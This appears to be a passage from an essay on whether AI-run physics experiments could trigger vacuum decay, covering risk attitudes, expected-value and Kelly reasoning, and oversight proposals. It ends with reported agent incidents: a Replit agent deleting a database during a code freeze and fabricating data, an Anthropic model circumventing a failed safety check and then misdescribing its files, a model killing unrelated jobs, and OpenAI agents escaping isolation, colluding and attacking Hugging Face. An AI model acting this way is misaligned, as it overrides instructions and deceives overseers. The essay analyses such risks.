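| CMS, an experiment at the LHC | 170.5 ± 0.8 | 1.1 standard deviations below |
| Average by the Particle Data Group | 172.1 ± 0.6 | 0.8 standard deviations above |
| Ball and colleagues, combining many measurements | 172.81 ± 0.26 | 2.6 standard deviations above |

CMS left out some effects that would have raised its result by about 1 GeV, putting it almost exactly on the limit.

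Other measurements are more precise, but physicists disagree about what they measure. In these, researchers reconstruct a top quark from the particles it decays into, then find the mass setting that makes a computer simulation match the result. That setting may differ from the mass in the stability calculation by 0.35 to 0.9 GeV, which is larger than the quoted errors.

*Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026) shows how much this matters. In both calculations, the vacuum is stable only if the mass is below about 171.1 GeV. The less precise mass of 172.4 GeV is 1.9 standard deviations above that limit, and the simulation mass of 172.57 GeV is 5.1 above it. The second result looks much more conclusive only because its error bar is smaller, but that error bar covers mistakes in the measurement and not the dispute about what the measurement means. *Constraining the real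 singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) concludes that present measurements cannot rule out a stable vacuum.

So the evidence favours a metastable vacuum but doesn't settle the matter. A collider that smashed electrons into their antiparticles could measure the top quark's mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV, using energies far below those of many cosmic rays. That would safely show whether the Standard Model predicts the lower valley. It wouldn't show whether the Standard Model holds at 10¹⁰ GeV, and unknown heavy particles that interact with the Higgs field could remove the valley.

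### A thousand Higgs bosons at once

The Soviet physicist Lev Okun helped develop the theory of vacuum bubbles in the 1970s. In *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* (2001), he recalls that when he first thought of a collider creating one, "my back shivered". He reassured himself that such collisions must already have happened in the early universe. A few months later he told Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, about this, but Sakharov was not reassured and said, "Nobody had collided two nuclei of lead."

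Cosmic rays have since provided a good answer about lead. But Sakharov's general point, that some conditions have never occurred in nature, applies strongly to the Higgs field. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) calculates that pushing the field over the ridge would take only about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram person by one metre. That energy would have to be concentrated in a region a few billion times smaller than a proton, as a thousand or more Higgs bosons (the particles of the Higgs field) acting together as a single smooth wave.

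Two particles are extremely unlikely to produce this wave, even if they collide with plenty of energy. For a thousand Higgs bosons, the probability is something like e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros. Great heat does not help much either, because a hot mass of particles raises the ridge. Strumia estimates that near the objects that accelerate cosmic rays, such as strongly magnetised stars, high-energy collisions may be up to 10⁶⁰ times as common as in the usual estimates for open space. Some of these collisions may have exceeded the energy at which the Higgs field becomes unstable, but a thousand cosmic rays have never collided at one point with that much energy.

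The universe's survival is therefore good evidence that ordinary violent collisions are safe, but not that a carefully arranged wave of Higgs bosons would be, because none has ever occurred in nature.

Strumia describes two ways a future civilisation might try. One uses more than a thousand colliders, each firing Higgs bosons at a common centre. The other uses at least four beams of electrons, all spinning in the same direction relative to their motion. Where the beams meet, they create a strong field that makes Higgs bosons accumulate. About 20 million electrons might be enough, with a total energy of about 150 million joules, which an electric car's battery can hold. But each electron would need several million times the energy of a proton in the LHC. Strumia calls these ideas "futuristic and unrealistic", and the electron scheme needs a fuller calculation to show whether it would work.

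In the electron simulations, at a beam strength of 90 in Strumia's units, the Higgs field grew for a while and then settled down. At 100 it seemed to settle in the same way, but then a bubble formed and expanded at the speed of light. An AI that raised the strength in small steps could see the field settle harmlessly many times and mistake this for proof of safety.

An AI might even have reason to create such a bubble as a source of energy. Strumia considers whether a civilisation could hold a bubble in place with beams of particles and extract energy from the vacuum. It might use the bubble to make a small black hole. A black hole of 100 billion kilograms would radiate about 100 gigawatts for some 10 million years, enough to power a hundred of the largest data centres. In one example, though, the operator would have less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a second before holding the bubble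 back took more energy than the bubble had released.

*Destroying the universe* estimates that there is about a 25% chance that some advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay deliberately. About 10 percentage points come from the Higgs field. The essay puts the chance that the Higgs field is metastable at 70%. If it is, a civilisation might create the wave of Higgs bosons (10%), or small black holes might set off the decay (20%) and a civilisation might be able to make them (30%). The chance that at least one route works is

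0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3)] ≈ 0.11.

The practical obstacles are enormous. Even the colliders in Strumia's first scheme would need an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon. According to the essay, success is very unlikely with the resources of the solar system.

An accident with the Higgs field seems even less likely, since nobody would arrange a thousand Higgs bosons into a spherical wave by mistake. The rest of the essay's estimate, a 16% chance that a civilisation could exploit some other instability, is more relevant to accidents. That instability would appear only in a theory combining gravity with quantum mechanics. Physicists have no such theory that they trust, so they can't say what would trigger the instability or how easily an experiment could do so.

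### What physicists believe

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) report what they think is the first structured survey of experts on the subject. They invited 105 researchers, and 20 replied, 17 of whom had published on vacuum decay.

On average, the physicists put the probability that the vacuum is metastable at 45.6%, but their answers fell into three groups. Seven answered between 70% and 95%, mainly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven answered 10% or less, mainly because they doubted that the Standard Model holds at such high energies. The other six answered 50%, and many of them meant by this that nobody could know.

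The survey's respondents then assumed that the vacuum was metastable and estimated the probability that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably trigger its decay, on purpose or by accident. Eleven physicists answered zero, five answered 90% or more, one answered 10%, and another answered 50%.

Stone and colleagues give the average as 18.8%, which cannot be right if those counts are correct. The answers add up to at least 510 percentage points, so the average over 20 people would be at least 25.5%. The counts cover only 18 people, and if the other two did not answer, the average would be between 28% and 31%. The paper's standard deviation of 42 points fits an average of about 30% but is too large for an average of 18.8%.

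Four of those who answered zero reasoned that if anything could trigger decay, it would have happened already, in the hot early universe or in some natural event since. Strumia's calculation weakens this argument, because heat and random collisions almost never produce the dangerous arrangement. Three said that the necessary energy was too high or that quantum field theory did not allow it. Two said that experiments act only locally and cannot affect the Higgs vacuum. That seems a poor reason for confidence, since every bubble starts locally and a single one would be enough.

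All five at the other end argued that a determined civilisation with unlimited technology could do anything the laws of physics permit. Their suggested methods included accelerators the size of the Sun and artificial black holes. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that technology has no limits. The laws of physics also permit someone to unscramble an egg by pushing every molecule back into place, but it is not obvious that any real civilisation could ever do that.

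The people who replied may not represent physicists in general. Some who declined feared that newspapers would use the results to frighten people about existing colliders, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same worry led some participants to give low answers. But people who think vacuum decay is a real possibility may be more likely to study it and to answer questions about it. Most participants were in Britain or the United States. In *Vacuum Decay*, an online post about the survey, Stone, Wright and Saleh add that scientists in China could not open the Google form. They also report that the average answer to the second question was higher, at 36.3%, among participants who had published on vacuum decay and were confident in their judgement.

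Finding the average estimate of the chance that technology could destroy the universe requires multiplying each person's two answers, then averaging the results. Multiplying the two published averages, which gives 9%, would be a mistake even if the second average were correct. Suppose that one physicist answers 90% to both questions and another answers zero to both. Their estimates of the combined chance are 81% and zero, which average 40.5%, but multiplying their average answers, 45% and 45%, gives about 20%. If instead one answers 90% and then zero, and the other zero and then 90%, both think the combined chance is zero, but multiplying the averages still gives about 20%.

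Even that would not give the chance of an accident, because the question was about what unlimited technology could do. The survey is more useful as evidence that experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all, so an AI that consulted them before an experiment would get no clear answer.

### A simple theory that fits all the data

A LessWrong user asks in *What qualities does an AGI need to have to realize the risk* how an AI could discover that vacuum decay was possible. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts, a principle called Occam's razor. Suppose the AI finds a simple theory that explains everything in nature, including black holes and exploding stars, and predicts a stable vacuum. A more complicated theory fits the same facts but predicts vacuum decay under certain artificial conditions. The AI adopts the simple theory, creates those conditions and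 destroys everything.

The fault here is in the AI's world model, which changing its motives would not by itself correct. Even an AI that cared nothing for people would have avoided the experiment if it had known what would happen, since the bubble would destroy the AI and whatever it wanted to achieve. The user even suggests that an aligned AI could be more dangerous, because it might not take the measures needed to stop others elsewhere in the universe from causing vacuum decay.

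Motives do matter if the AI keeps some doubt about its theory. A more exact version of Occam's razor measures a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recommends a rule of this kind for comparing new theories of the universe. The best theory minimises the length of the program plus the length of a description of the data given the theory.

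Suppose the two theories describe the data equally well, but the dangerous one needs a program 20 bits longer. If each extra bit halves a theory's probability, as in a common form of the rule, the dangerous theory has a probability of about one in a million. An AI that acts only on the best theory ignores this risk. An AI that considers both, and knows the experiment would kill everyone if the dangerous theory were true, calculates about 8,000 expected deaths. If it is trying to do what people want, it has good reason to stop and ask them.

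Kent points out that program length depends partly on the choice of programming language, so the number of bits is not fully objective. If a different language made the dangerous theory 40 bits longer instead of 20, the expected deaths would fall from 8,000 to less than 0.01. The AI also cannot give the dangerous theory any weight if it never thinks of it.

The Higgs field is an odd example for this scenario because the simpler theory predicts the danger. If present measurements are right, the Standard Model alone predicts a metastable vacuum, and physicists add new particles to the model to make the vacuum stable. An AI that followed Occam's razor would therefore take Higgs decay seriously. The scenario is more worrying for processes that appear only in theories more complicated than the known facts require.

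One reader replied to the LessWrong question that an AI that knew enough to run such an experiment would probably also know the danger. The user who asked the question conceded that the scenario was very unlikely but still thought it possible. The reader's argument is convincing for the Higgs field, because anyone who could build Strumia's machines would have to understand the field extremely well, and the machines have hardly any other use.

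The objection is weaker for discoveries in general, because people can produce an effect long before they understand it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and believed they had made new, heavier elements. They had also been splitting uranium nuclei, which nobody recognised until the end of 1938. Splitting a few nuclei was harmless, but the example shows that people can know how to create new conditions without knowing what will happen in them.

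The LessWrong user considers fixing this directly by forcing the AI to reject any theory that makes vacuum decay impossible. This would protect people only against a danger they had already thought of, just as a penalty for breaking vases doesn't protect the other fragile things in a room. It would also make the AI worse at physics if the vacuum is stable.

### Outside review

People could require an AI to submit its plans to independent physicists, as Brookhaven did with its collider. Reviewers might find an error in the calculations or an assumption the AI had never questioned. They could also refuse permission because they gave more weight to a remote risk than the AI did.

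Reviewers would have trouble evaluating a theory far beyond their understanding. Mathematicians can trust a proof that is too long for anyone to read if a computer has checked every step. A computer can likewise check that a safety calculation follows from a theory of physics, but not that the theory is true at energies where nobody has any data. In the terms that Ord and colleagues use for argument error, formal checking removes most calculation mistakes but does not remove mistakes in the theory.

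Independent AI reviewers would help to the extent that they were independent. If developers trained them on the same papers and they all learned to prefer simple theories, they might agree for the same bad reason. It would be more useful to ask one team to invent theories that fit all the known data and under which the experiment would be dangerous. If the team found any, it could suggest a smaller experiment to tell the theories apart. A good team's failure to find any would be reassuring.

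Rivalry could prevent a review or cut it short. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* quotes Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, who fears that competition between countries will lead them to take "terribly excessive safety risks". A government that hoped to get a new weapon or energy source before its rival would have a reason to choose friendly reviewers and to keep the experiment secret.

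### An AI that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would have no goals of its own. Because it would not run experiments or build accelerators, it could not destroy the world by doing either.

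The Scientist AI design also addresses the problem of the simple theory, because the system would weigh many theories by their probability instead of choosing one. Someone could ask it for the chance that an experiment would cause a catastrophe, and its estimate would include the small contributions from unlikely theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system to block any action by another AI whose estimated probability of causing serious harm is too high.

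This would be a considerable improvement on an AI that forms a theory and acts on it alone, but it would not remove the danger. Known data may never be enough to choose between two theories that differ only under conditions nobody has created, so a person or another AI would eventually have to create those conditions or leave the question unanswered. If the Scientist AI had missed the theory that predicts the danger, its reassurance could make people more willing to run the experiment.

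Laboratories would also be tempted to connect the AI to machines that act. A system that answers every question about an experiment could easily choose the next experiment, and a laboratory that let it do so would probably work faster. The protection therefore depends on people continuing to make the decisions.

### Whether people should make the discoveries first

Kent, the physicist who criticised the safety case for RHIC, argues in the 2026 paper that people should try to make transformative discoveries in physics before AI does. He supposes that they have perhaps 30 years, maybe far fewer, before AI takes over fundamental research. A discovery made while people still design AI systems and build values into them could help people steer what follows. If AI made the same discovery later, when it was designing its own successors, people might have little influence over how AI used the discovery.

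Kent is most concerned about a discovery that would increase computing power. He sees no plausible reason to expect particle physics to produce a new way of releasing energy within 30 years. But he thinks that quantum theory may be incomplete, and that a deeper theory might allow measurements that reveal more about a quantum system than present theory permits. Some theories of this kind would, in principle, allow computers much more powerful than quantum computers.

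Kent gives a 10% chance that such measurements are possible, a 4% chance that they would make computing much more powerful in theory, and a 1% chance that they would do so in practice in the medium term. He gives another 1% chance to a similar advance from new physical laws connected with consciousness. Kent admits that these figures may seem high, and his colleague Renato Renner, who has bet 100 cases of wine to Kent's one that physics will not go beyond standard quantum measurement by 2040, seems to agree. Kent argues that even if the chances were a thousand times smaller, the stakes might still justify the research.

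AI was already taking part in this kind of physics by late 2026. Kent writes that by 2025 an AI could have contributed to a collection of essays on the future of physics, though its contribution would arguably have been less interesting than a human one. In 2026 Strumia extended the paper on triggering vacuum decay, and acknowledges help from Claude and ChatGPT with the new work. The help was with theory, and nobody can build the machines the paper describes. But these AI systems had worked with scientific literature describing the danger long before any AI could cause it.

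Kent's argument for speed depends on whether an early discovery would leave people in a better position, which he lists as an open question. AI developers would probably get a much more powerful kind of computer soon after its discovery, whoever discovered it, and this could shorten the time left for steering AI. The computer would let an AI test more theories before running an experiment, which should make accidents from ignorance less likely. But an AI with a badly specified objective would use the same computer to pursue that objective more effectively.

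## A well-meaning AI that accepts a small chance of disaster

An AI could also understand a danger correctly, care about the people it might kill, and go ahead because it thinks the benefits are worth the risk. The LessWrong post *Some AI threats people aren't thinking about* (2026) argues that an aligned superintelligence might raise the chance of human extinction in this way. It compares the AI to skiers, who don't want to hit a tree at high speed but make it more likely by skiing.

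The post uses "aligned" to mean, roughly, trying to help humans flourish. Its author approves of skiing and, on reflection, would probably approve of what such an AI did. But the author still finds it strange that people could build an aligned superintelligence "which wipes us out by accident".

One weakness of the comparison with skiing is that skiers mostly risk their own lives, and anyone who dislikes the risk can stay at home. The AI would risk everyone's life, including the lives of people who had never heard of the experiment.

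### Achieving a goal and judging its consequences

The skiing argument assumes that the AI has weighed the benefits and dangers properly. The same post calls this ability "wisdom", which means foreseeing what achieving a goal would lead to and judging whether that would be good. It distinguishes wisdom from "intelligence", the ability to make plans and achieve goals. For example, someone may be clever enough to get a highly paid finance job that takes 90 hours a week without realising that they would be happier working in a bar.

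Wisdom in this sense is a capability, not a matter of alignment. A child who eats all the cookies in the jar wants what is good for them and believes this is it, but can't yet work out the consequences.

The post suggests that this kind of wisdom might lag behind other abilities. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, they may get better at programming and AI research very quickly while neglecting abilities that are harder to measure. Nobody can test the wisdom of a plan for the next century in minutes, the way a computer can test a program.

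### How small risks add up

Suppose that each of an AI's physics experiments has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. That is roughly the chance of dying in a day's skiing, although with 8 billion people at risk it amounts, by Kent's way of counting, to 8,000 expected deaths. If the experiments are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

The chance of disaster is about 9.5% over 100,000 experiments and 63% over a million. No skier lives long enough to ski for 100,000 days, which is 274 years, but a superintelligence with many laboratories might run 100,000 experiments quite quickly. To keep the total risk of those 100,000 experiments to one in a million, it would have to keep the risk of each one to about one in 100 billion. Reviewers who approved the experiments one at a time could easily miss how the risk adds up.

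However, the experiments may not be independent. If the danger comes from an undiscovered law of nature, that law holds either for every experiment or for none. The first experiment in each row of the table has a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster.

| Chance that the dangerous law holds | Chance of disaster per experiment if it does | Chance of disaster in 100,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|
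| Certain | 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | Certain | 0.0001% |

In the last row, if the world survives the first experiment, the other 99,999 are safe, so the whole programme is no riskier than a single experiment. A shared danger can therefore make the total risk much smaller than the simple calculation suggests.

It can also make the total risk much larger than the AI believes. Suppose the AI plans 100,000 experiments and calculates a risk of one in a billion for each, or 0.01% for the whole programme, but there is a 1% chance that its theory is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 10,000 per experiment. If the theory is wrong, the programme would almost certainly end in disaster, so the overall chance of disaster is about 1%, a hundred times the AI's figure. Separate small errors about each experiment would make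 some estimates too high and others too low, but one mistaken theory would distort every estimate in the same direction.

Harmless experimental results are some evidence against a dangerous physical law, but survivorship bias makes that evidence weaker than it looks. The evidence also applies only to conditions like those already tested, and an AI exploring new physics would have little reason to repeat the same experiment.

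### Bets that could end everything

Give the world as it is a value of 1 and an extinct world a value of 0. An experiment has a chance *p* of causing extinction and otherwise multiplies the world's value by *G*. Its expected value is (1 − *p*)*G*, so an AI that maximises expected value will run it whenever

*p* < 1 − 1/*G*.

If success would double the value of the world, the AI accepts any risk of disaster below 50%. It accepts a one-in-a-million risk for an improvement of just over one part in a million, and does the same with the next experiment.

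Scott Alexander's essay *Kelly Bets On Civilization* illustrates where this can lead with a gambler who has $1,000 and can bet on a coin flip once a day, at double or nothing. The gambler guesses correctly 75% of the time, so each dollar bet becomes $1.50 on average, and betting everything every day gives the highest average result. But a gambler who does this has a 76% chance of being broke after five days. After 50 days, the whole average comes from a less than one-in-a-million chance of having more money than exists in the world.

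The Kelly criterion, a rule from finance, gives a different answer. It chooses the fraction *f* of the gambler's money that maximises the average logarithm of their wealth, which here means maximising

0.75 log(1 + *f*) + 0.25 log(1 − *f*).

The best value is *f* = 0.5. The table compares the two strategies after 50 days.

| Daily stake | Average result | Middle result | Chance of ending with nothing |
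|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $640 billion | $0 | 99.99994% |
| Half | $70 million | $1.2 million | None |

Alexander argues that people should never stake everything, even on an excellent bet. Most technologies are good bets that risk much less than everything, and society mostly recovered from failures such as leaded petrol and thalidomide. A technology that could destroy the world risks everything. If people tried ten such technologies, each with a 50% chance of going well, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all.

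This doesn't refute the maximiser. A gambler who valued every dollar equally should still stake everything each day. The Kelly criterion suits someone who values each doubling of their money equally, which means valuing money by its logarithm. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so that person would never risk losing everything, whatever the odds. Applied strictly to extinction, the rule would forbid any act with even the slightest chance of ending the world.

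Alexander doesn't apply it so strictly. He accepts that every technology carries some such risk, even the first vaccination, and thinks a world that never tried to build AI would be "pretty depressing". His rule is persuasive against the even gamble, but it can't be used to decide whether to run an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

### How much extinction risk wealth can justify

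In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) tries to work out when people should stop using a risky AI, based on the value they put on their own lives. In his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction each year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI brings an expected loss of 1% of that value and a gain of 10% of a year's consumption, so people should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

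The value of life rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on their risk aversion, γ. When γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and when γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
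| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop at once in all three cases. The table shows that people who agree on every fact about the AI, and differ only in γ, could accept risks as far apart as 2% and 33%. It is not a forecast, because Jones invented the yearly risks of 1% and 2%.

At γ = 2, satisfaction is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. People now have 6 points, and infinite wealth would give them 7, so no amount of wealth justifies a risk of extinction above 1 in 7. At γ = 1, satisfaction has no upper limit, so enough wealth would justify any risk short of certainty.

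A ceiling also protects an AI against Pascal's mugging, which *Some AI threats people aren't thinking about* mentions as a danger for maximisers. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for a small payment. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, they can name a reward large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. They can't do this if no reward can be worth more than one extra point.

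But the ceiling does little to stop small gambles. At γ = 2, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction lowers expected welfare by 6 millionths of a point, which a permanent rise in consumption of 24 cents per person per year would offset. An AI that used this ordinary measure of human welfare would find many experiments worth that risk.

Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also helps them live longer, because the value of extra years of life falls more slowly than the value of extra money. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die anyway. Suppose a person has 40 years left and a successful superintelligence would raise that to 400. To maximize their expected years of life, they should accept up to a 90% chance that it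 kills them immediately.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who already exist. Anyone who also counts future generations must weigh their lives against the extra years. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic complains that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply is that the paper examines one moral stance, which could form part of a more plausible view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he rejects the bet though he is one of the people it is supposed to benefit.

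### Whose attitude to risk the AI should follow

An aligned AI therefore needs to know how people feel about risk as well as what they value. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with two bets on a fair coin. In the first, you win 10 points or lose 1, and in the second, you win 1,000,010 points or lose 1,000,001. Both bets gain 4.5 points on average, but nearly everyone would treat them differently.

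They describe two ways to set an AI's attitude to risk. It could act as the user's proxy and copy the user's attitude, or it could be more like an off-the-shelf tool, with an attitude that its developers choose or limit. Copying one user makes sense when the AI is booking that user's restaurant table, but much less sense for an experiment that could kill everybody, because a reckless user would then be choosing for the rest of the world.

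The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that someone choosing for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude, and that someone choosing for a group should defer to its most cautious reasonable member. For example, a driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission before driving them, but doesn't need permission to repair the belts first and arrive late.

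Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's caution accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of denying them gains. A client can reasonably complain about an overcautious financial adviser. The objection partly applies to AI too, since people would die if an AI delayed a medical discovery for safety's sake. But people can often still make the discovery later, whereas they can't recover from extinction, so Buchak's caution seems easier to justify for extinction risk than for investments.

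Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives a reason for designers to be less cautious than users. In Thoma's example, an automated rescue centre can send its team either to an accident where it is certain to save one person or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. But the designer is choosing for every rescue the system will handle. The safe policy looks unreasonable from that position, because over 100 independent rescues it saves 100 people, while the risky policy saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

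This argument holds only if the rescues are independent and the series continues after a failure. If one unknown fact decided all 100 rescues, the designer would have an even chance of saving 300 people or nobody, which is the original gamble with larger numbers. A rescue centre can also try again after a failure, but no experiment can follow one that destroys the world, so the loss can't be averaged out over later experiments. Thoma's case for ignoring risk and following the average therefore works for rescues and self-driving cars, but not for the experiments in the skiing argument.

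Finding out what risks people would accept is also harder when the possible disaster is human extinction. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, an AI could tell its user that the result had a 20% chance of happening and ask whether to keep making such decisions. Nobody could give this feedback after an extinction, so the AI would have to ask beforehand about a tiny probability. People's answers to such questions can vary widely, since the thresholds they proposed for acceptable risk from particle colliders differed by a factor of billions.

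### Risks that people would have accepted

As with the robot that gambled on clipping a vase, the test is whether people who knew everything the AI knew would also have run the fatal experiment. If they would have, the AI was unlucky, and accepting the risk was not a failure of alignment. If they would have refused the same experiment at the same odds, the AI's objective gave their safety too little weight, and better alignment would have saved them.

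Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish recklessness from negligence, which helps in judging an AI that never noticed the risk. A driver who knows the brakes are worn is reckless, while one who has never had them checked is negligent. Negligence is partly a matter of motive, because an AI that cared about people's survival as much as they do would look for dangers about as hard as they would want. If it looked that hard and still missed the danger, the remaining fault is in its knowledge.

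Relying on what people *would* accept is risky because the AI has to guess. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that plans a city in which every neighbourhood has the same supposedly ideal layout. It knows that most people wouldn't like the plan but believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it invents polls and hides complaints. They class this as misalignment. In the same way, an AI could convince itself that people would accept a dangerous experiment.

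Actual consent is much better evidence than imagined consent, and Shah and colleagues list several design options, including an AI that checks with its user before any important and irreversible action. For a risk to everyone, one user's agreement would hardly be enough. Even a worldwide vote would expose a minority to a danger it had rejected, as governments already do with many smaller risks.

### Whether mistakes deserve less attention

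Google DeepMind's safety plan (Shah et al.) treats mistakes, in which an AI doesn't know it will cause harm, as less dangerous than misalignment. An AI running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. A medical AI may make one if it reads only the digital records and misses something staff told each other in the corridor.

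An AI that knowingly accepts a small risk fits neither category well. It knows about the danger, and if its developer would have accepted the risk too, it isn't acting against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues say that their categories overlap and do not cover everything.

Besides the good record of ordinary safety engineering, they give two reasons for leaving mistakes out of the rest of their plan. Where people have protected a system against deliberate attack, the same defences should stop most accidents. Mistakes also come from a lack of ability or information, and developers are already working hard to make AI more capable. For cases that need more assurance, the plan offers three remedies:

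- **Keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes.** The leaders of the United States and China, for instance, have affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **Check each action before the AI carries it out.** An AI that cooled data centres had a system of this kind, which kept conditions within safe limits.
- **Introduce the AI in stages.** Developers of self-driving cars fix problems in easier settings before moving to more dangerous ones.

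In unexplored physics, though, a checking system would have no known safe limits to check against, and working in stages would give no warning of a danger that started suddenly.

Mistakes could also do much more harm as AI acts more independently, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. *Some AI threats people aren't thinking about* argues that an AI needs more wisdom as its influence grows, because a minor error then has larger effects. Making an AI more capable reduces its errors, but it also encourages people to give it more to do.

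Suppose AI systems take 1,000 high-stakes actions a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk is 0.1%. Now suppose the chance per action halves every year while the number of actions quadruples. After ten years each action is about a thousand times safer, but there are about a billion of them, and the chance of a catastrophe in that year is 64%. If the chance per action instead fell to a fifth of its previous value each year, the risk after ten years would be about 0.01%. Both rates of improvement are invented, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth for a superintelligence.

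Airlines show that safety can improve faster than use grows. They carry far more passengers than they did in the 1970s, yet far fewer people die in crashes, largely because investigators studied each crash and engineers fixed what had caused it. AI developers can learn in the same way from the errors that agents have made so far, which have been small enough for people to survive and investigate.

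## Damage done by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

AI agents have already done damage that nobody asked for, though nothing close to a catastrophe. The agents in these cases are language models that carry out tasks by running commands on computers, often for hours with nobody watching. They usually leave a log of their commands and sometimes a written record of their reasoning. These records make it easier to tell whether the damage came from a wrong objective or from ignorance.

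### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SFist (2025), the agent then made up reports and user data and told Lemkin that recovery was impossible.

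Lemkin's data could be recovered. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. An article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data.

According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, so it could have avoided the damage without foreseeing it. It is less clear why the agent went ahead. It later wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce a plausible apology even if it has no information about what caused its behaviour, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback.

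The agent may have given the freeze too little weight, which would be a wrong objective. Or it may have lost track of the instruction during a long session, in which case even an agent with a good objective could have deleted the database. A lost instruction is a weaker explanation for the invented reports, although language models also make things up without any apparent motive. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

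### Working around a safety check

Early in 2026, a developer at Anthropic asked the company's most powerful model to move some code. *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (Peiris, 2026) recounts the incident from an Anthropic safety report. An automated check reviewed each of the model's commands and blocked the risky ones. Partway through the job the check failed, which left the model unable to run the commands it needed.

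The model spent about 70 steps trying 25 different ways around the block, when it could have stopped and reported the fault. It began by rewording its commands and ended by trying to plant code in the developer's personal settings, which would have let it bypass the check in later sessions too.

The developer noticed and asked the model what it was doing. It replied that it had changed nothing outside the project folder and that its new files were "blocked or benign". One of those files was a script for running any command without the check. When the developer pressed it, the model admitted looking for ways around the block and called this "exactly the wrong instinct".

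Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the job and had no hidden agenda, and Peiris thinks this is probably right. The fault was in the objective, since the model had detected that something was blocking it and more knowledge would have made it better at getting past the obstacle. An assistant trying to do what the developer wanted would have reported the broken check, because a delay in moving some code would do little harm.

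Peiris argues that existing safety rules apply to one action at a time and so miss a series of acceptable steps that leads to a dangerous result. That weakness is real, but this case is an imperfect example of it, because planting code in someone's personal settings is objectionable by itself and the system that would have reviewed that step had failed.

A simpler incident involved an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, someone asked the model to end one evaluation job and warned it to be careful, but it shut down every evaluation job on the system.

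This resembles the example of the robot and the vase, because the other jobs had nothing to do with the request. The agent may not have realised that its command would affect them, in which case the immediate fault was ignorance. But the warning gave it a reason to check first, and an agent that cared enough about the other jobs would have done so.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests how well AI can exploit software flaws. For each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The designers had unintentionally made some tasks impossible, because the flaw didn't let anyone in.

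OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 joined in, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main account of the agents' reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

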